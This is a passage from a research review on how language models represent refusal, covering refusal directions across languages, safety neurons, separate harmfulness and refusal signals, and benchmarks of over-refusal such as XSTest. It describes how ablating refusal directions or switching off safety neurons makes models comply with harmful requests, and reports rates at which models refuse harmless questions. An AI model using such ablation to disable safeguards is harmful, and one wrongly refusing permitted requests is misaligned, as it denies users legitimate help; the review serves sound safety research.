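Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik is so high to begin with that it has little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room each removal closes:

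Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before)

where *c* is the compliance rate as a fraction. A Δ of 1 means that removal eliminated every remaining refusal, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative value means that the model refused more.

Belarusian is much like English on this measure, although Qwen complies with a quarter of harmful requests written in Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any of the four languages. This fits the Bashkir direction, which had almost no effect in English. When Ivanova removed it in Bashkir, the model refused more often (Δ = −1.30).

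The conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect on refusals in Tajik, but it eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, so the direction must overlap with whatever controls refusal in those two languages.

These results may mean that the model has no refusal signal in Bashkir or Tajik, or that it has one but refuses too rarely for researchers to estimate it. Qwen refused about 69 of the 572 test requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

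The effects of the English direction favour the second reading. Removing it cut those refusals to about 13 in Bashkir and 5 in Tajik, so most refusals in these languages depend on the same direction as refusals in English. Adding it reduced compliance to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, so the later parts of the network can turn the signal into a refusal in both languages, though less reliably than in Belarusian, where compliance fell to 1%.

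Small samples are probably not the whole problem, though. Let *d* be the true distance between the harmful and harmless averages, *s* the typical distance of a request from the average of its own group, and *n* the number of requests in each group. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one should then be roughly

1 / √(1 + 2*s*² / (*nd*²))

Bashkir's silhouette score was 0.046, which implies that *d* is about 0.44 times *s*. Even with ten requests in each group, the formula gives a similarity of 0.70. The actual similarity between Bashkir and English was −0.01 at the depth where Ivanova measured the English direction, so chance errors in the averages would be unlikely to hide a Bashkir direction that truly matched the English one.

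A more likely explanation is that the Bashkir average contains very little refusal. If the model would have answered most of the harmful requests, subtracting the harmless average would mainly pick up other differences, such as topic and style. Wang and colleagues' filter should prevent this, but it relies on the first word of a reply, which may be a poor guide in a language the model writes badly. In Yoruba, for example, the filter identified Llama 3.1's refusals by the English word "I".

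Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction lines up better with the English one deeper in the network, while the Tajik direction lines up better at a shallower point. A refusal signal could therefore exist in these languages but appear at a different stage of processing.

Researchers could help decide between the readings by mixing English requests that the model refuses with ones it answers, in the proportions found in Bashkir, and calculating a direction from the mixture. If that direction also failed to control refusal, the failure in Bashkir would be evidence about the method more than about the model.

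Ivanova's results come from one model. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and is least confident about the Bashkir ones. Some of the replies counted in the 88% and 92% compliance rates may be useless, since she counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance.

### Neurons that languages share

Many smaller parts of the network combine to produce a direction. Different parts could push activations in the same direction in different languages, so finding a shared direction doesn't show that the languages use the same parts.

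Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. A neuron here is a single row or column of the weights in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. For each language, they switched off each neuron and measured how much the model's output changed. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if switching it off had a large effect on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. The safety neurons that a language had in common with English were its shared safety neurons, and they made up less than 0.3% of the total.

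The researchers then switched off each language's safety neurons and measured compliance on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The compliance rates rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model and test | All safety neurons | Random control | Shared safety neurons | Random control |
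|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AdvBench-x | 25.9 | −0.2 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3, MultiJail | 32.6 | 2.7 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | 36.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Switching off the shared neurons made both models less safe, and the random control shows that this was not simply due to the number of neurons switched off. But the control is fairly weak, because most randomly chosen neurons have little effect on the model's output. A stricter control would switch off neurons that affect the output as much as the shared ones do but have no special connection with harmful requests.

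Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that other languages lack defences of their own and rely on the safety neurons they share with English. In Qwen3, switching off the shared neurons had about a third of the effect of switching off all safety neurons, and in Llama 3.1 about a sixth, although the paper describes the effects as comparable.

The average for all safety neurons includes English, while the average for shared neurons covers only the other six languages (Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Nepali and Afrikaans). Including English could have raised the first average, but not by enough to explain the difference. The published averages imply that Qwen3 normally complied with about 0.4% of the English requests in AdvBench-x. Even if switching off all the safety neurons had raised this to 100%, compliance in the other six languages would still have risen by an average of at least 13.6 points,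 compared with 9.5 for the shared neurons. For Llama 3.1 on the same test, the rise would have been at least 27 points, compared with 6 for the shared neurons.

Safety in these languages therefore seems to depend heavily on neurons that they don't share with English. The full set contains more neurons, though, so each language-specific neuron may still matter less than each shared one. The researchers suggest that the language-specific neurons handle surface features. If those neurons help the model recognise a harmful request in Bengali, for example, before a shared mechanism produces the refusal, the results would fit the intermediate account well and be compatible with the near-parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found.

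### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The directions measured by Wang and colleagues and by Ivanova could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate them using the model's mistakes, because only one of the two is present when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

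They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat models add to show that the user has finished.

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests than to the harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so those same requests were closer to the harmless ones that it answered. This gives a direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a direction for refusal at the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues' slides, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

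Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so checking whether it refuses is not enough to tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

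That last result is ambiguous, since "No" is both the correct answer and a word a refusal might contain. A reader made a related objection under a post about the paper, that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues, who wrote the post, replied that the direction mainly leads the model to produce words associated with refusing. A harmful request is a better test because the correct answer is "Certainly". In the example on the slides, adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No", but a direction that represented harmfulness should have made "Certainly" more likely.

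In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions in the middle of the network ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge more at some depths than at others in five model families. In Llama 3.1, they diverged most in the late layers.

Aziz and colleagues distinguish between missing the harm and failing to act on it, which correspond to these two signals. The wrongly answered requests in Zhao and colleagues' study show that at least the models they tested sometimes detect harm but fail to act on it.

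Because harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a removal test that shows refusals in two languages pass through the same direction doesn't show that the model recognises harm equally well in both. The test deletes the refusal signal regardless of how strong it was in each language. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of harm than refusal directions do.

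### How a shared mechanism could fail in particular cells

A harm signal that is weak across a whole language would make the model less likely to refuse every kind of harmful request. If refusal fails mainly on, say, weapons requests in Bengali, the signal has to be weak for that combination in particular. This could happen if some concepts carry over between languages better than others.

Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, found that in larger models, the representations of matching concepts in different languages have very good linear alignment. Linear alignment means that one fixed transformation, such as a rotation, converts the activations for English words into those for their translations. The alignment was best between languages with similar structures, and better for abstract concepts than for physical ones. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) adds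 that a language's alignment with the shared concepts depends on its proportion of the training data.

Suppose that a model has a detector for weapons that learned to respond to one direction in activation space, mostly from English text. If the same concept in another language points in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the English one, the detector receives 60% of the usual signal. In an invented model, every detector passes its signal *h* to a single refusal mechanism, and

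log-odds of refusal = 8*h* − 4

Fraud, the more abstract concept, has an alignment of 0.9 in the second language:

| Request | Harm signal *h* | Log-odds of refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, English | 1.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Weapons, English | 1.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Fraud, second language | 0.9 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Weapons, second language | 0.6 | 0.8 | 69% |

The model has one refusal mechanism with one threshold, yet language and kind of harm interact by 2.4 in log-odds. Removing the refusal direction would stop refusals in all four combinations of language and harm, so the removal test would not reveal the problem. If the second language had reduced the signal to 0.6 for both kinds of harm, both refusal rates would be 69% and there would be no interaction.

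Each part of this explanation has some support, but the explanation as a whole is untested. Peng and Søgaard studied concepts in general, and a request contains much more than the name of a physical object. The audits only modestly support the prediction that physical harms have the largest gaps, because the high figure for theft in Zhang, Patel and colleagues' results came mostly from one request.

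Poor alignment between languages also doesn't explain the two best-supported anomalies in the audits. Grok was least safe in English, where its detectors should work best, so a different threshold in each language remains the better explanation. Llama 3 failed on tax fraud in Italian, even though Italian is fairly similar to English in structure and tax fraud isn't a physical concept.

Llama 3's weights are public, so researchers could measure its harm signal on those Italian requests. If the signal were much weaker than in English, that would suggest the model recognises that kind of harm poorly in Italian. If it were just as strong, the problem would be in the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

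## Do different kinds of harm share one refusal signal?

Refusals of different kinds of harmful request seem to depend largely on one shared signal. Removing a single direction can stop a model from refusing requests about crime as well as requests about hate speech, although the model still refuses many requests for other reasons, such as a lack of ability. The signals a model uses to recognise harm vary more between kinds of harm, and some lead to refusal more readily than others. The experiments behind these findings vary the kind of harm but not the language, so they cannot show directly why a model fails on a particular kind of harm in a particular language.

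### Eleven sets of refusals

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Six sets contain harmful or sensitive requests, such as those for help with crimes, for hate speech, or for professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Four have little to do with safety. Their requests are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark that contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

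For each set, the researchers measured a direction by difference in means, using 32 of its requests and 32 harmless ones. These are some of the cosine similarities between the resulting directions in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Direction | Crime | Hate speech | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | – | 0.42 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
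| XSTest | 0.72 | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Across all 11 sets, directions from different sets typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to zero. Directions from different samples of the same set had an average similarity above 0.95, so chance does not explain the lower values between sets. However, most of the low values involve the four sets without harmful requests. The directions for crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 to each other.

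The researchers then shifted activations along each direction. They tested harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that the model normally refused and some that it normally answered. With a strong shift, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. Llama 3 and Qwen mostly behaved the same way, though the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen. Joad and colleagues compare refusal to a single control knob that any of the directions can turn.

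Strong shifts exaggerate this similarity, because all directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. With a moderate shift, Gemma refused 56% to 82% of harmless requests when shifted along the seven directions measured on harmful or sensitive requests, but only 38% to 40% when shifted along the other four.

Removal showed a clearer difference. The researchers removed a direction measured on safety requests, then tested Gemma on requests it had always refused. It now refused none of the requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and no more than 15% in any other safety set. In the four sets without harmful requests, it still refused 34% to 45%. The paper summarises the remaining refusals of these harmless requests as roughly 30% to 50% across its three models, but the rates for incomplete requests were only 11% in Llama 3 and 15% in Qwen. The division was also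 less clear in Llama 3 because it still refused 43% of the requests in one safety set.

### What cosine similarity can and cannot show

Two refusal signals can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even when they share nothing. Joad and colleagues took the harmless requests for ten of the 11 sets from the same pool. Suppose the averages for fraud, weapons and harmless requests are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The lines from the harmless corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Three sets of text that differed only in topic or style could produce this result, even if the model refused none of them. The typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

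The similarities between different kinds of harm are higher than this, but that may be partly because of where the requests come from. The harmful requests in the sets for crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice all come from one benchmark, SorryBench, while the harmless requests come from another, WildGuardMix. Any difference in style between the two benchmarks would make all four directions more similar. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the direction for a safety set from a third benchmark, CoCoNot, has similarities of 0.81 to 0.89 with these four.

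The XSTest direction is a better check because it uses its own harmless requests, which resemble the unsafe ones. Its similarity is still 0.72 with the crime direction and 0.61 with the hate speech direction, but only 0.10 with unsupported requests and −0.06 with incomplete ones. So the overlap between kinds of harm is probably real, but much of the overlap between harmful requests and the other sets may come from the shared pool of harmless requests.

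Differences in topic can also affect a direction. Joad and colleagues labelled the requests by subject and found that every set covers many subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11. No subject is unique to one set, but the proportions of subjects still differ between sets.

They also rewrote requests to invite a different type of refusal while keeping the same topic, and measured new directions from the rewritten requests. When they rewrote safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction increased the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The directions from three rewrites of other types of request as safety requests had smaller effects, raising the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The directions from the remaining two rewrites had no such effect. These directions evidently contain information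 about the type of refusal, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between two directions comes from topic.

Similarity also affects the two causal tests differently. Suppose that a measured direction has a cosine similarity of *c* with the direction that really controls refusal. A shift of size *a* along the measured direction moves activations by *ac* along the true one, so a large enough shift can cause refusals even when *c* is small. Removal has no equivalent of a larger shift. At any one point in the network, the fraction of the true signal that it leaves in place is

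1 − *c*²

which is 75% when *c* is 0.5 and 19% when *c* is 0.9.

This may explain a puzzling result from a second removal test. Removing any one of the 11 directions eliminated at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. Removing the hate speech direction eliminated only 0.4%, although strengthening it had made the model refuse everything. Removing another direction, measured on different requests from WildGuardMix, eliminated 96% of refusals in the safety sets and 25% in the others. A failed removal is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of harm have separate mechanisms, because the measured direction may be a poor estimate of a direction they share.

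### Features inside the directions

A direction measured by averaging can combine several signals. To separate them, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₖ*d*ₖ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the activation. The method is called sparse because almost all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

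The autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features at each layer. For each of the 11 sets, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused requests from harmless ones that the model answered. In the middle of the network, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. The paper also reports that 893 features appear in all 11 lists, which is impossible if some pairs of lists share only 767.

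Even the pairwise figures may overstate the overlap. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 features are active at a time at this depth. So a list of 1,000 probably includes many features that barely distinguish refusals from answers, and these could appear in every list for reasons unrelated to refusal.

When Joad and colleagues strengthened the average of the ten highest-ranked features in each set, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the set. Random features had much weaker effects. Some of the top features recurred across sets, and a language model labelled them as responding to topics such as illicit content and disinformation. Others were specific to one set, such as features for harassment in the hate speech set and for transcribing audio in the set of unsupported requests.

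These labels partly depend on the examples that the labelling model was given. It labelled one feature as requests with missing content in the combined data, as requests for malware in the crime set, and as requests for transcription in the unsupported set. So a feature that appears in several sets may not mean the same thing in each. The mixture of common and specific features resembles what the intermediate account describes, but it doesn't show that the specific features feed the common ones.

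### Harm signals for particular categories

Harm recognition seems more divided than refusal in Zhao and colleagues' results, but other researchers have found almost complete overlap.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 simple classifiers on activations from Llama 3.1. Each learned to distinguish one kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hatred, from ordinary instructions, and each gave a direction. At every layer but one, a single component accounted for at least 95% of the 55 directions' total squared length. If *n* directions have equal lengths and every pair has the same similarity *c*, the main component's share is

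(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

so a share of 95% implies a similarity of about 0.95. This is well above the 0.5 that a shared set of harmless requests can produce by itself.

However, the harmless requests were general instructions that differed from the harmful ones in topic and style, and a classifier can use any such difference to tell them apart. The words that triggered the classifiers most strongly included "say", "top" and "stopped". Removing the main component had little effect on safety, raising the share of replies to harmful requests that were rated safe from 89% to 91%. The model's refusals therefore did not seem to depend on the direction the classifiers had found for identifying harmful text.

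Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, made closer comparisons by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one similar in topic and form. For example, they paired a request for a post mocking an ethnic group with a request for one celebrating the group's contributions. They used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all of them.

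Difference in means gave a harm vector *v*_c for each category and a general harm vector *v*_g from the mixed set. The researchers then removed the part of each category's vector that lies along the general one. What remains is the category residual:

residual_c = *v*_c − (*v*_c · *u*)*u*, where *u* = *v*_g / |*v*_g|

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the general harm vector was (2, 0), the fraud vector (3, 1) and the hate vector (3, −2). The direction *u* is (1, 0), so removing the general part sets the first number to zero. The residuals are (0, 1) for fraud and (0, −2) for hate. The original fraud and hate vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.61, but their residuals point in opposite directions.

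A residual might contain a signal of harm or only reflect the topic. To find out, the researchers added residuals to activations for harmless requests in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, then asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, while the other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none. The order of the categories by effect was very similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

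The models were less similar in which residuals caused refusals, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. With 11 categories, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.59 runs from about 0 to 0.88. But for every pair of models, agreement was lower on refusal than on harm.

Qwen had the sharpest contrast between the two:

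| Residual added in Qwen | Increase in requests judged harmful | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

The test used about 100 requests, so the two refusal rates correspond to roughly one and seven refusals. The difference in harm judgements is far too large to be due to chance. A signal that makes Qwen classify text as harmful can therefore have almost no effect on whether it refuses.

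One possible explanation is that models learn to recognise harms from similar web text, while each developer's fine-tuning connects those harms to refusal differently. Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation against training data, but it would fit Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis that categories of harm form in pretraining. The residuals may also still contain topic information. Adding the hate residual to a harmless request could make it resemble a request about hatred, which a model might reasonably treat as harmful.

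The researchers also tracked how adding each residual affected later layers. Each residual is at right angles to the general harm vector at the layer where they added it, but most residuals made activations in later layers more similar to that vector. Random directions at right angles to the vector had a weaker effect. The intermediate account predicts this result if category-specific signals feed a general one.

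The signal that triggers refusal may differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal responded to harm in two and to broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. GPT-OSS was one of the two models where refusal responded to harm, but the evidence for it was only correlational.

### Several directions that control refusal

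Difference in means gives one direction per comparison, so it can't show whether other directions would also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them with little effect on replies to harmless requests.

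In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the researchers found groups of up to five directions at right angles to each other. Any combination of these directions in positive amounts also controlled refusal. They call the region these combinations cover a cone.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the researchers removed one, the signal along another often weakened in later layers, because each layer transforms and mixes the output of earlier ones. They therefore looked for directions that could each be removed while leaving the signal along the others nearly unchanged throughout the network, and found several. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing four or more of these together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction.

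The study doesn't link any of these directions to a particular kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons. The search optimised all of them for the same target replies. The model might use all of them whenever it refuses a harmful request, whatever the kind of harm. Removing each direction separately and comparing the effects across harm categories would test this.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence about learning in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, because they compared a model's activations before and after safety fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests that use various tricks to avoid refusal.

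The largest change was along a dominant direction that responded to harmful subjects and predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller changes, at right angles to it, corresponded to ways of framing a request, such as fiction or role-play. Some strengthened the dominant signal and others weakened it. Removing one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing requests that used one trick, but it still refused the rest. Removing the dominant direction eliminated all the refusals the model had newly learned.

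This result combines the accounts, since the dominant direction looks like a shared mechanism and the smaller ones look like learned links to surface features. Pan and colleagues suggest these links may be spurious correlations. The training data consisted largely of disguised requests, so ordinary safety training might not produce as many of them. The method also finds only what fine-tuning changed, so it would miss any separate detectors for fraud and weapons that the model had from pretraining and that fine-tuning did not change.

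### How a model refuses

Directions can have similar effects on whether a model refuses but different effects on what it writes. Joad and colleagues strengthened each direction while Gemma responded to harmful requests. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's nature or lack of ability. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated a clear request as unclear. The directions for crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice led mainly to objections about safety or ethics, so the differences in style were mostly between directions for harmful requests and directions for other requests.

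Gemma usually declines requests for its hidden instructions by describing itself as a language model. When Khindkar and Povarova added a direction measured on harmful requests, the frequency of safety-related terms in its replies rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the requests, but now often described them as harmful. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which account for part of the increase.

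In the opposite test, adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests changed the style much less. The harm direction therefore seems to carry more information about the wording of a refusal.

The researchers also switched off the sparse autoencoder features most associated with each type of request:

| Features switched off | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
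|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Each group of features mainly affected its own type of refusal. This is better evidence of separate components than the similarity of 0.25 between the two directions, although each percentage comes from only 10 to 20 requests. The test also compared harmful requests with questions about the model, so a similar test on fraud and weapons would be more relevant to the unevenness in audits.

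Khindkar and Povarova interpret their results as favouring two separate circuits over two detectors that feed one refusal mechanism. But switching off the harm features near the end of the network also made the model more likely to answer questions about itself. This late overlap would make sense if both detectors fed a shared process that produces the refusal.

### Varying language and harm together

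These experiments compare kinds of harm or refusal within one language, while the studies of language compare languages without separating kinds of harm. For example, Aziz and colleagues combined all kinds of harmful request to calculate one harmfulness direction per language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that how much safety features mix with features that identify a language depends on the model.

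No study appears to have measured a separate direction for each combination of language and harm. *Minionese* comes closest. Its method can combine classifiers for different harm categories within each of 18 languages, but the paper uses only the categories "all" and "unknown", so it can't compare harms such as fraud and weapons.

Researchers could calculate an interaction between activations in much the same way as they do for audit results. Let *v*_Lc be the harm vector for category *c* in language *L*. The interaction is

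*i*_Lc = *v*_Lc − *v*_L − *v*_c + *v*

where *v*_L is the average for the language across categories, *v*_c is the average for the category across languages, and *v* is the average of all the vectors. On the strict shared-concept account, *i* should have almost no component along the refusal direction. A negative component would mean that the refusal signal in that cell is weaker than its language and category would predict. Researchers could then check whether the same cells have unexpectedly high compliance rates.

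This would not need a very large dataset. Joad and colleagues found that 32 requests were enough for a stable direction, and M-ALERT has many more than that in each cell. MultiJail has only about half of those 32 in each cell, which would be marginal. Writing a matched harmless request for each harmful one in every language would be harder. The researchers would also need to measure the interaction at several layers, because Park and colleagues found that a signal at right angles to the general harm signal in one layer can strengthen the general signal in later layers.

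## Do refusals follow the wording or the meaning?

Refusals follow both the wording and the meaning of a request. One alarming word can make a small open model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, even when the word is irrelevant. But different words trigger refusals largely through the same internal signal, and models still refuse most harmful requests after a milder synonym replaces the most alarming word. A shared judgement that relies too heavily on wording would explain these errors better than a list of memorised words.

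### Harmless questions that look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They come in ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, and definitions. The researchers edited these questions as little as possible to make 200 clearly unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program, becomes a question about killing a person. A model that follows the meaning should answer the first and refuse the second.

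These were the full refusal rates in 2023. A system prompt is standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless questions | Unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
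| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of harmless questions to lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to refuse prompts that contain a word such as "killing", whatever the prompt asks. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta has not published the data.

Llama 2's replies support this explanation. With the original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, although it mostly recognised the context. It partly refused 17 of the 25 questions containing figures of speech, typically rejecting the literal meaning and then answering the figurative one. The model had understood these questions, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the refusals.

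The system prompts, however, acted much like a change in the threshold for refusing. Adding one to Mistral raised the log-odds of full refusal by about 3.1 for unsafe questions and 2.6 for harmless ones. Removing Llama 2's system prompt lowered the log-odds by about 1.6 for unsafe questions and 1.3 for harmless ones. In each model, the shifts were similar for both kinds of question, as they would be if the prompt only made the model more or less cautious.

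A threshold can't explain all of these results. GPT-4 refused as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 did without a system prompt, but fewer than half as many harmless ones, so it was better at telling them apart. GPT-4 wrongly refused 52% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, but no more than 8% of any other type of harmless question. Mistral with its safety prompt refused to justify discrimination against many groups, but it justified discrimination against trans and disabled people.

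Newer models rarely refuse the harmless questions in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of these questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer collection. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar questions, and some FalseReject requests may be less clearly harmless. About half of the refusals from Anthropic's Opus 5 came from a separate classifier that screens requests, so they don't show what the model itself learned.

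### The effect of a single word

XSTest's questions differ in many ways besides their alarming words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) isolated the effect of single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using only English requests.

Adding an unrelated alarming word to requests that the models otherwise answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless requests that the models refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unremarkable word instead changed them by at most 2 points.

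In these models, wording affects refusal even when the request stays the same. But a word's effect can vary with the kind of request, which is evidence against a fixed rule from word to refusal. The researchers measured how strongly each of 71,583 words pushed one model, Qwen3.5-4B, towards refusal, first with harmless requests that the model tended to refuse and then with harmless requests that it almost always answered. The two rankings of words had a correlation of only 0.32. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because rankings from two halves of the first set of requests had a correlation of 0.95. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in the first ranking and the 70th in the second.

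The model also seemed to misread the added words as part of what the user wanted, and to refuse based on that reading. When the researchers added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless requests, 98.6% of the resulting refusals addressed the added word as part of the request.

To find out whether different words work through the same signal, the researchers paired 24 alarming words with neutral words of similar length and added each to 96 requests. For request *p* and word pair *w*, they took the difference *D* between the activations with the alarming word and with the neutral one, and split it into four parts:

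*D*_pw = μ + *A*_p + *B*_w + *I*_pw

Here μ is common to all requests and words, *A* depends on the request, *B* depends on the word, and *I* is the interaction between them. Just before the reply, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared length in Qwen3.5-4B, twice as much as *B*. At the position of the word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted whether the model would refuse.

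Signals for separate words therefore merge into a largely common one before the model replies, much as in the funnel that Lindsey and colleagues described. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the common shift. The exceptions, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal. This hints at a difference between kinds of harm, as do the category-specific features that Joad and colleagues found, but three words are weak evidence. Reversing the common shift removed 41% to 92% of the refusals that the added words had caused, depending on the model.

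A word's effect was also fairly predictable from how Qwen3.5-4B represents that word before any context, with a correlation of 0.78 for words left out of the fitting. The model therefore seems to generalise to related words, including many that its safety data may never have contained. If training had attached refusal to each word separately, the effects of some words should be of little use for predicting the effects of others.

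Replacing the most alarming word in harmful requests with a milder synonym lowered refusal rates by 8 to 23 percentage points, so most refusals remained. The average harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the drop in refusals may be a reasonable response to a changed request, because a milder word can make a request less harmful as well as less alarming, and only language models checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. A quarter of the harmful requests had no suitable synonym because any word for the subject named the harm, so this method could not separate wording from meaning in those cases.

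### Errors in both directions

Over-refusal on its own is compatible with a model that is simply too cautious. A model that refuses harmless requests and also complies with harmful ones is harder to explain. Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusal in English are 3 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones. A second language could change them in several ways:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
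|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 2% |
| Weaker refusal signal: both log-odds fall by 2 | 73% | 0.2% |
| Lower threshold: both log-odds rise by 2 | 99% | 12% |
| Poorer discrimination: harmful falls by 2, harmless rises by 2 | 73% | 12% |

A weaker signal alone cannot make the model refuse more harmless requests. If the model refuses more harmless requests and also answers more harmful ones, it must have become worse at telling the two apart.

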